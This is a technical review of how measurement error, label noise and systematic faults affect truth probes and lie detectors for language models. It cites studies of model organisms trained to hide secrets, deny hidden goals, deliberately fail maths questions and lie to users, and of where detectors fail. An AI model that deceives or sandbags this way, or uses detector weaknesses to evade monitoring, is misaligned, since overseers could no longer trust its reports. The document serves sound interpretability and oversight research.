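The most direct way to check the correction is to predict the result of averaging many readings, then compute that average. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, did this for the similarity between the activations of image models and language models. A caption describes only part of a scene, so Kutlu treated several captions of the same scene as noisy readings. On 5,000 video clips, Kutlu used two captions to predict the similarity after averaging 6, 12 or 18 other captions. The average error was at most 0.004, and the upper end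 of its interval was at most 0.014, within the tolerance of 0.03 set in advance.

The same kind of test failed on photographs. The average errors were only 0.009 to 0.014, but the intervals extended as far as 0.035. Kutlu blames limited precision, which is plausible because the photograph test made its predictions on half the images and checked them on the other half, while the video test used the same clips for both.

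Correction also changed which model scored higher. On the video clips, a small sentence encoder called MiniLM had a raw similarity of 0.268 to the main image model, compared with 0.171 for the much larger language model Pythia-6.9B. After correction, MiniLM scored 0.516 and Pythia-6.9B scored 0.546. MiniLM's raw score was higher because it represented different captions of the same clip more consistently.

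One layer of a smaller Pythia model had a raw similarity of 0.004 and a corrected similarity of 0.919. Kutlu warns against interpreting such a figure because the correction's denominator is close to zero. A researcher using a probe on obscure facts could mistake a similar result for a hidden signal.

Kutlu found that the Spearman–Brown formula slightly underestimated the benefit of averaging. This happens when captions and scenes vary along different directions in the activations. The score of a single linear probe has only one dimension, so the problem doesn't arise. A probe study could therefore use the ordinary formula to predict the effect of averaging more wordings.

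#### A correction that failed its own test

Simulated data offer another check, because the researcher knows the right answer. Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, studied scores meant to show which steps mattered when an AI agent carried out household tasks in a text-based simulation. To measure how much a step mattered, Zhang reran the task from that point, sometimes with the original action and sometimes with alternatives. The reruns were noisy, so Zhang corrected the correlation between the scores and the rerun results, and planned to report an upper limit on how well the scores tracked the rerun results.

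Before running the simulation, Zhang set a rule that the corrected upper limit could fall below the nominal correlation of 0.30 in at most 5% of runs, but it did so in 18.7%. Zhang withdrew the corrected limit, kept the calculation only as a sensitivity analysis, and reported the uncorrected results. A probe study could run a similar simulation with its own numbers of facts and wordings before applying a correction.

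Another concern for AUROC, which depends only on order, is that high reliability in the usual sense doesn't guarantee that averaging will put the items in a stable order. In a later experiment by Zhang, increasing the number of reruns per action from 1 to 16 raised the ordinary correlation with an independent set of reruns from 0.24 to 0.74, but raised the rank correlation only from 0.24 to 0.33. The gap might be much smaller for a probe, because many steps in the experiment had identical results, which is unlikely for probe scores.

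#### When the reliability belongs to a different measurement

Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) examined how well one language model can convey a concept to another in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*. The first model labels texts according to a prompt, and the second has to write a prompt that would reproduce the labels. They tested whether better recovery of the labels correlates with more accurate labelling, and corrected the correlation for noise in both measures.

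Spangher and colleagues estimated each reliability by splitting the data in half. The reliability of a half must be converted with the Spearman–Brown formula before it can be used to correct a correlation based on all the data. They disclose that they made this conversion for three kinds of task and omitted it for the other three. For creative writing, the corrected correlation is 0.61 with the conversion and 0.78 without it.

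Converting half-data reliabilities to full-data reliabilities changes whether the code review result falls within the preregistered range of 0.37 to 0.51. The observed correlation was 0.33. Correcting it with the half-data reliabilities of 0.71 and 0.39 gives 0.62, which is above the range. Converting the reliabilities first raises them to 0.83 and 0.56 and gives a corrected correlation of about 0.48, which is within the range. For peer review, the corrected correlation without the conversion was so unstable that it exceeded 1 in 42% of resamples.

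Spangher and colleagues also tested the association against labels from a stronger model, which they describe as less noisy but not as ground truth. The correlation across concepts was 0.25 (p = 0.40). Each kind of task had only five to eight concepts, too few for this test to support or contradict the corrected figures.

#### One model as an instrument for another

An instrumental-variables correction can also use two models' scores as its two readings. In *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed*, Espinal Maya (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to score how much AI could help with each of 18,796 work tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4 to score a fifth of them again. Using Sonnet's scores as an instrument for Haiku's raised the estimated association with wages from 0.080 to 0.100.

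Only one coefficient, an interaction term in the wage equation, has both a corrected estimate and one from an external instrument, and the two are far apart. The correction changed the coefficient from 0.048 to 0.041, while the external estimate was 0.234. The paper's abstract nonetheless describes the corrected results as consistent with the external estimates. Espinal Maya suggests that the external instrument also corrects for other biases, which could explain the difference but would not make the two estimates consistent.

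The correction also requires the two models' errors to be independent. On 114 tasks, Haiku's scores correlated at 0.77 with Sonnet's but only 0.41 with those of GPT-4o-mini, a model from another company. Sonnet's scores correlated at 0.31 with GPT-4o-mini's. If all three models measured the same thing with independent errors, Haiku's reliability would be 0.77 × 0.41 / 0.31, or 1.02, which is above the maximum possible value of 1. Chance could produce such a small excess in 114 tasks, but so could errors that the two Claude models share.

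Espinal Maya recommends instruments from the same family of models because they agree more closely. This advice is risky, since shared errors also increase agreement and make the correction too small. Using one probe as an instrument for another trained on the same statements would have the same problem.

#### Noise in a model's internal support

Attenuation also matters when the finding is a shallow slope. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) studied what models do when a tool suggests an answer, such as a calculator reporting 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, which is really 127. Before showing the model the suggestion, they measured its internal support for that answer as the log-probability it gave the answer. They then tested how strongly this support predicted the model's final preference.

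A model that combined its initial view with the new evidence by Bayes' rule would have a slope of 1. In arithmetic, Kawada and Kellis found slopes of 0.20 to 0.65, and concluded that the models gave too little weight to their initial view. Noise in the measured support would also flatten the slope. For noise alone to produce these slopes from a true slope of 1, the reliability of the support among candidate answers to the same question would have to equal the observed slope, from 0.20 to 0.65. The log-probability is exact for any one prompt, so this noise would have to come from the choice of prompt. Measuring the support under several wordings would show how large it is.

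## Which probe failures cannot be attenuation?

Random measurement error pulls AUROC towards 0.5 but, under ordinary conditions, never past it. A probe that reliably scores below chance must therefore have a systematic fault, which a reliability correction can't repair. But many systematic faults leave AUROC above 0.5, where they can look just like random error.

### The below-chance test

If the scores in each class are normally distributed, the test follows from the AUROC formula. Random error multiplies Φ⁻¹(AUROC) by √R, which is never negative, so it can shrink this value towards zero but can't change its sign. The result also holds for other distributions if true statements are at least as likely as false ones to score above any given cut-off and if the errors have the same distribution in both classes.

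When the first condition fails, noise can push AUROC below 0.5. Suppose every false statement has a stable score of 0, while 60% of true statements have a stable score of 0.1 and the other 40% have −10. AUROC is 0.60. Adding random error with a standard deviation of 1 to each score lowers it to 0.32, because the true statements at 0.1 now outscore false ones only slightly more than half the time, while those at −10 still almost always score lower. The root cause is the stable scores rather than the noise. True statements already scored about 3.9 points lower on average, so comparing the class means would have exposed the fault.

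Fosgate (2006), in *Non-differential measurement error does not always bias diagnostic likelihood ratios*, added six kinds of simulated error to a blood test for brucellosis in cattle and water buffalo. AUROC fell from 0.973 to between 0.928 and 0.959. Errors that shifted the readings up or down on average lowered it no more than errors with the same spread centred on zero. But results in one fixed middle band went from being 3.3 times as common in infected animals as in uninfected ones to 0.37 times as common under the most damaging error. Random error can therefore reverse what a range of scores indicates, so the below-chance test should use AUROC over all the scores.

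Labels that disagree with the model's beliefs can also take AUROC below 0.5, but only if the model believes false statements more often than true ones. This might happen with a collection of common misconceptions or a set of questions chosen to provoke associated hallucinations. It wouldn't happen through ignorance alone, because a model that guesses is no more likely to choose the false version than the true one.

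A study also has to rule out chance and flaws in its own evaluation. With 75 true and 75 false statements, a useless probe would score between about 0.41 and 0.59 in 95% of tests. It can score much lower under leave-one-out cross-validation, a common choice for small datasets, in which the researcher holds out each example in turn and trains on the rest. With 50 true and 50 false statements, the training set is 49.5% true when a true statement is held out and 50.5% true when a false one is. A classifier that finds little signal predicts close to the average of its training labels, so it rates held-out true statements slightly lower than held-out false ones.

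Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025) found in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* that this bias gave logistic regression an average AUROC of 0.23 on random data. When they also dropped a random training example with the opposite label to each left-out example, the average returned to about 0.5. The bias grows as the signal weakens, so a small study of obscure facts is especially vulnerable to it.

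### When two labels coincide in training

A probe's AUROC can fall almost to zero even though the activations still contain the information. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu demonstrated this with a simple game. The model's instructions state a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for its value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and the code that links letters to values changes on every trial. The probe reads the activations just before the answer.

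Every trial has two labels, the secret bit and the prescribed answer, which are identical on ally trials and opposite on rival trials. A researcher who fits a probe only on ally trials uses the same training data, and gets the same weights, whichever label they intend. They therefore cannot tell from those trials whether the probe reads the secret bit or the prescribed answer.

On rival trials, the two interpretations make opposite predictions. Suppose that a trial with a secret bit of 1 scores higher than a trial with a bit of 0 in only 3 of 100 pairs. The probe's AUROC for the truth is then 0.03. Swapping the labels reverses every comparison, so the same scores give an AUROC of 0.97 for the prescribed answer. The two values always add up to one if ties count as half.

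Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals on every test trial. Across three training runs, a probe fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the secret bit at the final layer. A probe fitted on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same held-out activations. A linear probe could therefore still recover the bit after training, although the first result alone might suggest that training had erased it from the model or hidden it.

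Part of the second probe's advantage in this comparison may come from extra data, because it had about 700 training examples instead of 350, including labelled rival trials. The secret bit also appears in the prompt, so the probe may be reading a retained copy of it. To test this, Jayabahu made the model work out the bit by comparing two quantities. The probe fitted on both kinds of trial then stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in later layers, whereas the stated bit was readable by layer 4. This is good evidence against simple copying, but the model in this version lied on only about half of its rival trials, and three attempts to train a model to lie reliably on the task failed.

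Matching labels make an inversion possible but don't guarantee one. Probes fitted on ally trials had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for two models that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit. In a simpler version of the game, the AUROCs for three runs of another model were 0.205, 0.479 and 0.531, so a single score below 0.5 is weak evidence of a stable inversion.

A truth probe trained on famous facts is open to the same confusion. Among such facts, the true statement is usually also the one the model would make itself and the one whose names most often occur together. The probe could be tracking any of these three properties, which coincide less often on obscure facts. Suppose it tracks how strongly two names are associated, and ranks the statement with the stronger association higher in 95% of pairs. If the true statement has the stronger association in 80% of obscure pairs, AUROC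 for those pairs is 0.77. If it does in only 30%, AUROC is 0.32. The fault is the same in both cases, but only the second would fail the below-chance test. A score below chance is therefore strong evidence of a systematic fault, but scoring above chance isn't evidence that a probe is free of one.

### Inversions caused by wording and context

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", then tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". On Llama-3.1-8B, probes from layers 4 to 10 classified the affirmative statements almost perfectly but had an AUROC near zero on the negated ones, which means they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. Both kinds of statement require the same knowledge, so the model's ignorance can't explain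 the reversal.

A probe that detected only whether a city and a country belong together would behave this way, because "not" reverses the truth of a statement without changing which names match. In the middle layers, the same method produced probes that worked on both kinds of statement. Poulis and colleagues traced the change to two directions in the activations. At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, compared with about 10% for a direction that doesn't. At layer 12 the two explained about the same amount, and in later layers the second explained more. A study of obscure facts should therefore include negated statements, especially if it probes an early layer.

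Earlier parts of a conversation can have a similar effect. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a factuality probe on yes/no questions and read the activations of Gemma 3 27B as it processed each possible answer. After they told the model that it was "opposite day" and added two examples, the probe scored wrong answers to new science questions higher than right ones.

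They then added opposite-day prompts to the training data, and the new probe no longer failed under this instruction. Its scores still reversed when they replayed a conversation about whether the model was conscious, and again when they replayed one in which the model came to describe itself as a god. The scores reversed on questions related to the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", but stayed roughly the same on general science questions. Random error would not reverse the scores on just one topic.

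It is harder to say whether the probe or the model's belief changed. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model may be playing a role the conversation calls for. A science-fiction story presented openly as fiction had a much weaker effect. Either way, the experiment shows the limits of training on mixed contexts. Opposite-day prompts separated truth from the expected answer in one situation, but the two could still coincide in the rest of the training data.

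### Separate probes can create a difference

Jayabahu's game also shows that fitting a new probe for each condition can be misleading. *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports results for one Llama-3.1-8B model given 14 versions of an instruction about how to treat rivals. Probes fitted separately on the ally trials of each version had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, which would suggest that some instructions reversed the model's representation of truth. The AUROCs of a single frozen probe, fitted under a fifteenth version, ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000.

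On one version, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same rival trials. Both had classified the held-out ally trials perfectly, so the usual check did not reveal the problem. The model's behaviour did not explain the spread in scores either. Two versions led the model to deceive rivals at almost the same rate, about 80%, but the refitted probe scored 0.998 on one and 0.080 on the other.

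A study that fits one probe to known facts and another to obscure facts runs the same risk, as with Vicidomini's AUROCs for common facts and CounterFact. Each probe may do well on held-out facts of its own kind while detecting a different feature. The first might track belief and the second how natural a sentence sounds. The difference between their AUROCs would then reflect both a change in the model and a change of probe, and a reliability estimated for one probe couldn't be used to correct the other's score.

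Freezing the probe removes this problem, but it can make information seem missing or reversed when it is neither. When Jayabahu applied a probe fitted on stated bits unchanged to bits that the model had to infer, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282. Probes refitted on the inferred bits reached an AUROC of 1.000 by layer 24.

Reporting both kinds of probe makes such disagreements visible. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* did so for versions of Llama 3.3 70B trained to take on the characters of historical figures. On a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones, the refitted probes showed two changes after the most intensive form of character training:

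- False claims that the figure's era believed rose by 0.201 relative to similar false claims that it would have rejected.
- Modern truths that the era rejected fell by 0.146 relative to truths that it accepted.

The frozen probe confirmed the first change but not the second. Either the refitted probes were measuring something other than truth, or the frozen probe missed a real change because the direction had moved. There is reasonable evidence that the direction moved. The refitted directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.40 with the original, compared with 0.82 after a simpler kind of fine-tuning. Fitting error should affect both comparisons, so it is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The character-trained models also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the base model did, which supports the result from the refitted probes.

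### Systematic failures above chance

The hardest failures to recognise are systematic ones where the probe scores just above 0.5. Ying and colleagues produced one by telling a model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Because the user then expects false statements, the researchers labelled the true ones as lies. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored about 0.55 on these "expectation-inverted" lies, similar to their score on sycophantic answers.

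A probe that read the literal truth perfectly would score near 0 on this test, because the labels are the reverse of the truth, while one that read whether the statement met the user's expectations would score near 1. A score of 0.55 could come from a probe that reads some of each, even if every reading is exact. The reverse experiment supports a systematic cause, since a probe that Ying and colleagues trained on expectation-inverted lies had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements.

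Noise is also an implausible explanation for the AUROC of 0.55. To lower AUROC from 0.95 to 0.55, random error would have to make up 99.4% of the variance within each class. Yet probes trained on each kind of lie scored above 0.95 on that kind, and one probe trained on all the datasets did well on all of them. Missing knowledge doesn't explain the sycophancy result either, because that result was much the same when the researchers kept only questions the model had first answered correctly.

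The failure depends on the model's training. In a related comparison, probes trained on factual, logical and fictional statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The directions for sycophancy and ordinary truth were also less alike in the chat models, so chat training seems to have moved them apart.

Poulis and colleagues found a comparable failure with facts that the model knew well. They trained a probe on statements about two cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", and tested it on similar statements about five cities. Its AUROC was 0.57, while a probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82. Much of the loss therefore came from using the wrong direction. The second probe also fell well short of the near-perfect scores on simple facts. The remaining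 loss could come from a weaker signal, more noise or information that a linear probe can't extract. Longer statements may also have contributed.

The prompt's wording also affects the best probe direction. In one experiment, putting the question "Is the following correct?" before each simple factual statement made it almost perpendicular to the direction for the bare statement. If a study uses one format for obscure facts and another for known facts, researchers could mistake the effect of the format for a difference in the model's knowledge.

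### Changed direction or added noise?

A good first check is to refit the probe on obscure facts and test it on held-out obscure facts. If the refitted probe does much better than the frozen one, the activations contain information that the frozen probe missed. If both do badly, the comparison provides little evidence about the direction.

Noise in the activations can change the direction that logistic regression finds, so a successful refit doesn't prove that the representation of truth has moved. Suppose, for example, that a probe uses two activations, and that true statements average 2 points higher than false ones on each. On known facts, the two activations vary independently within each class, each with a variance of 1. The best linear probe weights them equally and has an AUROC of 0.98.

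Suppose that on obscure facts the frozen probe scores 0.81 and a refitted probe scores 0.93. At least two changes could produce these scores. Wording noise could raise the variance of the first activation from 1 to 9, or the class difference could shrink by a quarter and rotate by 53 degrees.

| | First activation becomes noisier | Truth signal turns and weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | 0.81 | 0.81 |
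| Refitted probe | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Angle between the two best directions | 39° | 53° |
| Angle between the differences of means | 0° | 53° |
| Frozen probe, average of 16 wordings | 0.96 | 0.81 |

The last two rows can distinguish between the explanations, because random noise doesn't bias the difference of means and averaging over wordings removes most of that noise. The first three rows don't help, since both explanations produce a better refit and a new best direction.

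In a real study, fitting error would make the angle larger than zero, so the angle between probes fitted on known and obscure facts has to be clearly larger than the angle between probes fitted on two halves of the obscure facts.

### What a reliability correction does to a biased probe

The AUROC formulas that Rosner and colleagues describe have no term for systematic error, so they treat a bias that repeats in every reading as signal. Food diaries have this kind of bias. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* explains that people misreport their diets in ways that depend on personality and culture, and that they repeat the same bias in each new diary.

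A probe's repeatable errors that are unrelated to truth, such as higher scores for some names than others, still affect the corrected AUROC. An error that tends to raise the scores of true statements is more harmful, because it widens the gap between the classes, which the correction then enlarges.

Suppose a probe measures only how familiar a statement sounds, not whether the model believes it. Familiarity raises the average score of true statements by 1 point. Within each class, stable differences have a variance of 1 and random error has a variance of 4, so reliability is 0.20. The observed AUROC is 0.62, and the correction raises it to 0.76. As a measure of belief, the probe should score 0.5, so the correction more than doubles the error.

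The correction lowers the AUROC of an inverted probe. With a reliability of 0.5, the formula turns an AUROC of 0.35 into 0.29, which is correctly what the probe would score without random error. But the lower figure makes the probe look like a better detector of falsehood, when it may be detecting the expected answer or a negated sentence.

Correlations have the same problem when two measures share errors, as Li and Ni's two image scores did. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* gives a version of Spearman's formula that subtracts a further term for the shared part of the errors. To use it, the researcher needs to know how large that part is.

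Researchers should therefore check for bias before correcting for noise. If they suspect that a probe is responding to familiarity, they can collect true and false statements, both familiar and unfamiliar, and measure the gap in probe scores between true and false statements of similar familiarity. For the probe that responds only to familiarity, that gap would be zero, and correcting for reliability would leave its AUROC at 0.5.

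## What does attenuation change in claims about lie detection?

Lie detectors perform much worse on models trained to lie than on models prompted to lie. Cooney and colleagues, who made the largest such comparison, conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. Wrong labels, noisy detector scores or a real failure of the detectors could each have caused the worse performance, and the correction formulas help distinguish these causes.

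### Prompted and trained lies

The prompted test, Varied Deception, contains about 5,000 trivia answers, half from prompts that encourage honesty and half from prompts that encourage lying. The trained test uses 13 model organisms, models deliberately trained to show a behaviour. They cover seven secrets, such as inventing academic citations or deliberately failing maths questions, in two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. Each organism discusses its secret in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and then denies the secret in its answer. Cooney and colleagues asked each organism about its own secret and about secrets it didn't have, so some denials were lies and others were honest.

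They tested four detectors:

- The Apollo probe learns from activations recorded under honest and deceptive instructions. Its score is an average over the tokens of the answer.
- The Did-You-Lie probe asks the model whether it lied and reads the activations at its "yes" or "no".
- Unrelated Questions asks 50 yes/no questions that have nothing to do with the lie and classifies the pattern of answer probabilities. It doesn't use activations.
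- The chain-of-thought judge is another model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the conversation and the reasoning but not the system prompt.

The table gives median results for the first three. "Lead kept" is the score's distance above 0.5 on trained lies divided by its distance above 0.5 on prompted lies.

| Detector | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained | Lead kept | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | Lead kept |
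|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Unrelated Questions | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0 |

The judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models.

On prompted lies, all four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Fewer wrong labels could explain part of this trend, because label errors lower all the detectors' scores together. But they can't explain all of it, because on Llama 3.3 70B the Apollo probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.84 and the judge only 0.53, although both were scored against the same labels.

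### Could wrong labels explain the fall?

Let p be the share of answers labelled as lies that are lies, and q the share of answers labelled as honest that are lies. Under the label-error rule, wrong labels multiply every detector's lead over 0.5 by the same factor, p − q. The prompted test may also contain wrong labels. If so, the ratios in the table reflect only the extra error in the trained test, which would still be the same for each detector.

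The AUROC ratios of 0.61, 0.68 and 0.28 differ too much for label error alone to explain them. A common factor of 0.64 would fit the two probes well, predicting AUROCs of 0.76 for Apollo and 0.74 for Did-You-Lie. But it would predict 0.78 for Unrelated Questions, which scored 0.62.

Label error alone doesn't explain the drop in balanced accuracy either. It should shrink a probe's lead over chance by the same factor on balanced accuracy as on AUROC, yet the Apollo probe kept 61% of its lead on AUROC and 6% on balanced accuracy. The likely reason is a badly placed cut-off. Cooney and colleagues set each probe's cut-off to flag 1% of answers to a collection of ordinary instructions, and Apollo's cut-off separated the new lies from the new honest answers very poorly. If the scores for lies and honest answers follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of 0.68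 at the best cut-off.

Unequal ratios don't rule out random noise, because the amount of noise can differ between detectors. If the prompted scores contained no noise, then on the trained models random error would have to make up 75% of the variance within each class for Apollo, 64% for Did-You-Lie and 96% for Unrelated Questions to explain the ratios. Only repeated readings of the same answers could show whether it does. There is some reason to doubt it, because Unrelated Questions lost the most even though it combines fifty responses, which should cancel much of the independent noise in each one.

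#### A weak limit from the judge

The judge's score limits how many labels could be wrong. A perfect detector would have a balanced accuracy of ½ + (p − q)/2, so the judge's 0.82 requires p − q to be at least 0.64. If errors are equally common among labelled lies and labelled honest answers, at most 18% of the labels are wrong. If only the labelled lies contain errors, at most 36% of them are wrong. At p − q = 0.64, the correction raises both probes to 0.89 but Unrelated Questions only to 0.69, far below its 0.93 on prompted lies.

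This limit is unreliable because the judge is not independent of the labels. Cooney and colleagues discarded answers whose chain of thought showed no clear sign of the secret belief, and the judge reads the same reasoning. They also trained the models on examples of reasoning that shows the belief. A model might therefore write "I do know the user is female" by rote, without a belief that affects anything else. The filter would keep that answer and the judge would call it a lie. Both would be wrong, so more than 18% of the labels could be wrong.

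The limit is also based on medians over several organisms. Labels could be almost perfect for some secrets and poor for others, and the ratio of two medians needn't match the ratio for any one model.

#### Removing the training

Cooney and colleagues ran a further experiment that separates some of the causes. They put the secret about the user's gender in the system prompt of an untrained Qwen 3.5 27B. The model could then read the fact it was meant to hide, so it was less likely to lack the belief.

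On this version, the Apollo probe had an AUROC of 0.68 and Unrelated Questions had 0.65 to 0.70. Both had failed before training, so training can't be the main cause of their low scores on this secret. Did-You-Lie scored 0.90 to 0.93, which suggests training caused its later fall. Training might have left the model without a firm belief, weakened the signal or changed its direction. Using one correction factor for all the detectors would hide these differences.

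### When a probe can recover the labels

Cooney and colleagues checked the labels in Harm Pressure Choice, a hazardous-science dataset from Liars' Bench, a public collection of lies. They disputed the labels on 34% of the lies and 13% of the honest answers. If all these labels were wrong, p − q would be 0.53 and a perfect detector would have an AUROC of about 0.77.

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained a probe on half of a dataset and tested it on the other half, although they used a different model. On Harm Pressure Choice, the probe scored 0.75 at one layer and 0.82 at another, roughly what the disputed labels would allow. The higher score could mean that some disputed labels were right, or that the probe learned to predict the labelling mistakes.

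Label noise does not explain the results on two other sets well. On denials of knowing the user's gender, probes trained on other data scored 0.29 to 0.61, while the probe trained within the set scored 1.00, which random label errors would have made impossible. On denials of hazardous knowledge, probes trained on other data scored 0.12 to 0.42, while the probe trained within the set scored at least 0.94. Scores so far below 0.5 suggest a systematic fault.

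Moustafa and colleagues call the within-set score an optimistic upper bound. A probe trained on examples from the same dataset may recognise a topic or phrasing that happens to correlate with the lies. Its success shows that the activations contain enough information to predict the labels, but not that the model represents the answers as lies.

### Better probes or an easier test?

The later study *Telling FIBS* makes the results on trained models look much less discouraging. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained new probes on 152,980 labelled conversations, using activations from six layers, and tested them on seven of the organisms that Cooney and colleagues built. A simple ensemble of linear probes had a median AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.75 for each of the two earlier probes.

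Cleaner labels could in principle explain the whole improvement. If p − q was 0.64 in the first study, correcting for label error would raise its score from 0.75 to 0.89. But both studies used the chain of thought to select lies, so the second study's labels may not be much cleaner.

The new questions may have been easier. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared its probabilities for "No" and "Yes". This method needs no training data, so a better training set can't have helped it reach its median AUROC of 0.91 on the same seven models. Running the old probes on the new questions, and the new probes on the old ones, would show how much each change contributed.

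The strongest kind of probe in *Telling FIBS* still scored only 0.63 on one organism, a model that fails English maths questions on purpose. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not believe it has a hidden goal when asked about it. For label error to explain the score, about two thirds of the responses labelled as lies would have to be honest, assuming that the probe could otherwise reach 0.90 and that all the honest labels were right.

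The evidence is mixed. Cooney and colleagues found that, on 94% of new maths questions, the maths models reasoned about underperforming. This suggests that they hold the belief while solving problems, though they may not hold it when answering questions about themselves. The probe's AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. The example may have created the missing belief or given the probe an easier contradiction to detect.

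#### The same denial, with and without a lie

Hollinsworth and colleagues built an eighth organism to test whether a probe reacts to lying or to the topic. The model secretly promotes a fictional company, Bird Labs, if the system prompt describes the user as a business customer, but behaves normally if it describes a free user. It denies having this goal in both cases, so the denial is a lie only to business customers.

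The probe separated these lies from honest denials of other goals with an AUROC of 0.997. With free users it should have scored 0.5, because every denial was honest, but it scored 0.745. The probe must react partly to something other than lying, unless the model still knows about the goal it would pursue with someone else. An AUROC of about 0.75 can therefore arise even when every statement labelled a lie is honest, and the label correction would wrongly treat this score as a weakened signal of lying.

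The contrast was much clearer at a fixed threshold. A threshold that flagged at most 2% of honest answers to business customers caught 94% of the lies to them, but flagged only 2% of the corresponding denials to free users.

#### Lies with a tested belief

Another experiment in *Telling FIBS* has better evidence of belief. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked models each multiple-choice question ten times and kept only the questions that got the same answer every time. They then added a hint pointing to a different answer and compared replies that followed the hint with replies that didn't. On Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, their strongest probe scored close to 1.

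This is good evidence that probes can detect some lies whose labels don't depend on the model's chain of thought. It is much weaker evidence about uncertain beliefs, because a model that gives the same answer 90% of the time would pass the ten-answer test on only 35% of questions.

### Detectors on unfamiliar lies

Detectors that don't use probes also transfer poorly. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples from 12 situations that lead models to lie, then trained Gemma 3 models to answer whether a conversation contained a lie. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie included in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds.

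The main experiments used labels revised in a review by GPT-5, which changed about a quarter of the originals. If a quarter of the labels in both classes were still wrong, a perfect detector would score exactly 0.75. But a score of 0.95 on familiar lies means that random errors affected at most 5% of the labels there, too few to lower a good detector's score to 0.75.

Systematic label errors are a better explanation. Suppose a model changes its answer because a role-play prompt changed its belief, and the researchers label every such change as a lie. A detector can learn to recognise role-play, score well against these labels and then fail on a different kind of lie. Hopkins and colleagues suggest this explanation, and also that some false answers are reflexes and that a model may have no access to the reason for its answer. For instance, some models chose a wrong option because it had a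 star next to it and then gave a plausible reason that didn't mention the star, but they weren't hiding anything if they didn't know why they chose it.

Asking a larger model, Qwen3-235B, to identify the lies worked better than this training, with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. That doesn't prove the labels were right, because GPT-5 had produced them, also by reading the conversations, and two language models may use similar criteria for what looks like a lie.

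#### Results from an open competition

In July 2026, 19 teams competed in Aletheia's Quest to detect lies told by models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. The organisers labelled an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently said when not under pressure. The research group EleutherAI led for most of the month with a method that mainly asked a second model to check the facts.

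The Did-You-Lie probe that the organisers supplied as a baseline had a mean AUROC of only 0.565. On Iris, one of the two test sets, it scored 0.854 for Qwen but 0.338 for Gemma. EleutherAI's final method scored 0.983 on the same Gemma answers. If that method was independent of the labelling errors, fewer than 2% of the labels could have been wrong, so wrong labels can't explain the probe's low score for Gemma. After the contest, EleutherAI tested five linear probes on a wider collection of lies, and each scored significantly below chance on at least one dataset.

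This limit on label error is stronger than the one from the chain-of-thought judge, because the labels came from repeated questions and not from the reasoning that a detector reads. But a method that checks facts detects false statements, not all of which are lies, so it would probably flag an honest mistake about an obscure town.

EleutherAI found a related problem with a test of claimed ignorance. The researchers chose 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong. They paired every question with the same reply, in which the model said it didn't know. The reply was a lie for the first group and honest for the second.

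Three judge models separated the groups with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76, although the replies were identical. Whether a judge could answer the question itself separated them better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Models tend to know the same facts, so a judge can guess what another model knows without any evidence from that model. A study of obscure facts should include this comparison, because a detector can score well by estimating how well known each fact is.

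### Lies without an instruction

The least encouraging results concern lies that models tell without being instructed to. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) gave Llama models a system prompt containing sensitive information and asked a question related to it. Their linear probe had an overall AUROC of 0.94 on the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.98 on the 70-billion-parameter model.

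These figures mostly describe instructed lies. On the larger model, only 122 of the 2,928 deceptive replies were spontaneous, or about 4%. If a probe ranked every instructed lie correctly and had an AUROC of 0.53 on the spontaneous ones, its combined AUROC would still be 0.98.

The researchers therefore compared each deceptive reply with a truthful reply to the same question. The table shows how often the deceptive one scored higher.

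| Model | Probe trained on | Spontaneous lies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | The model's own replies | 0.61 |
| Llama 8B | An existing dataset | 0.54 |
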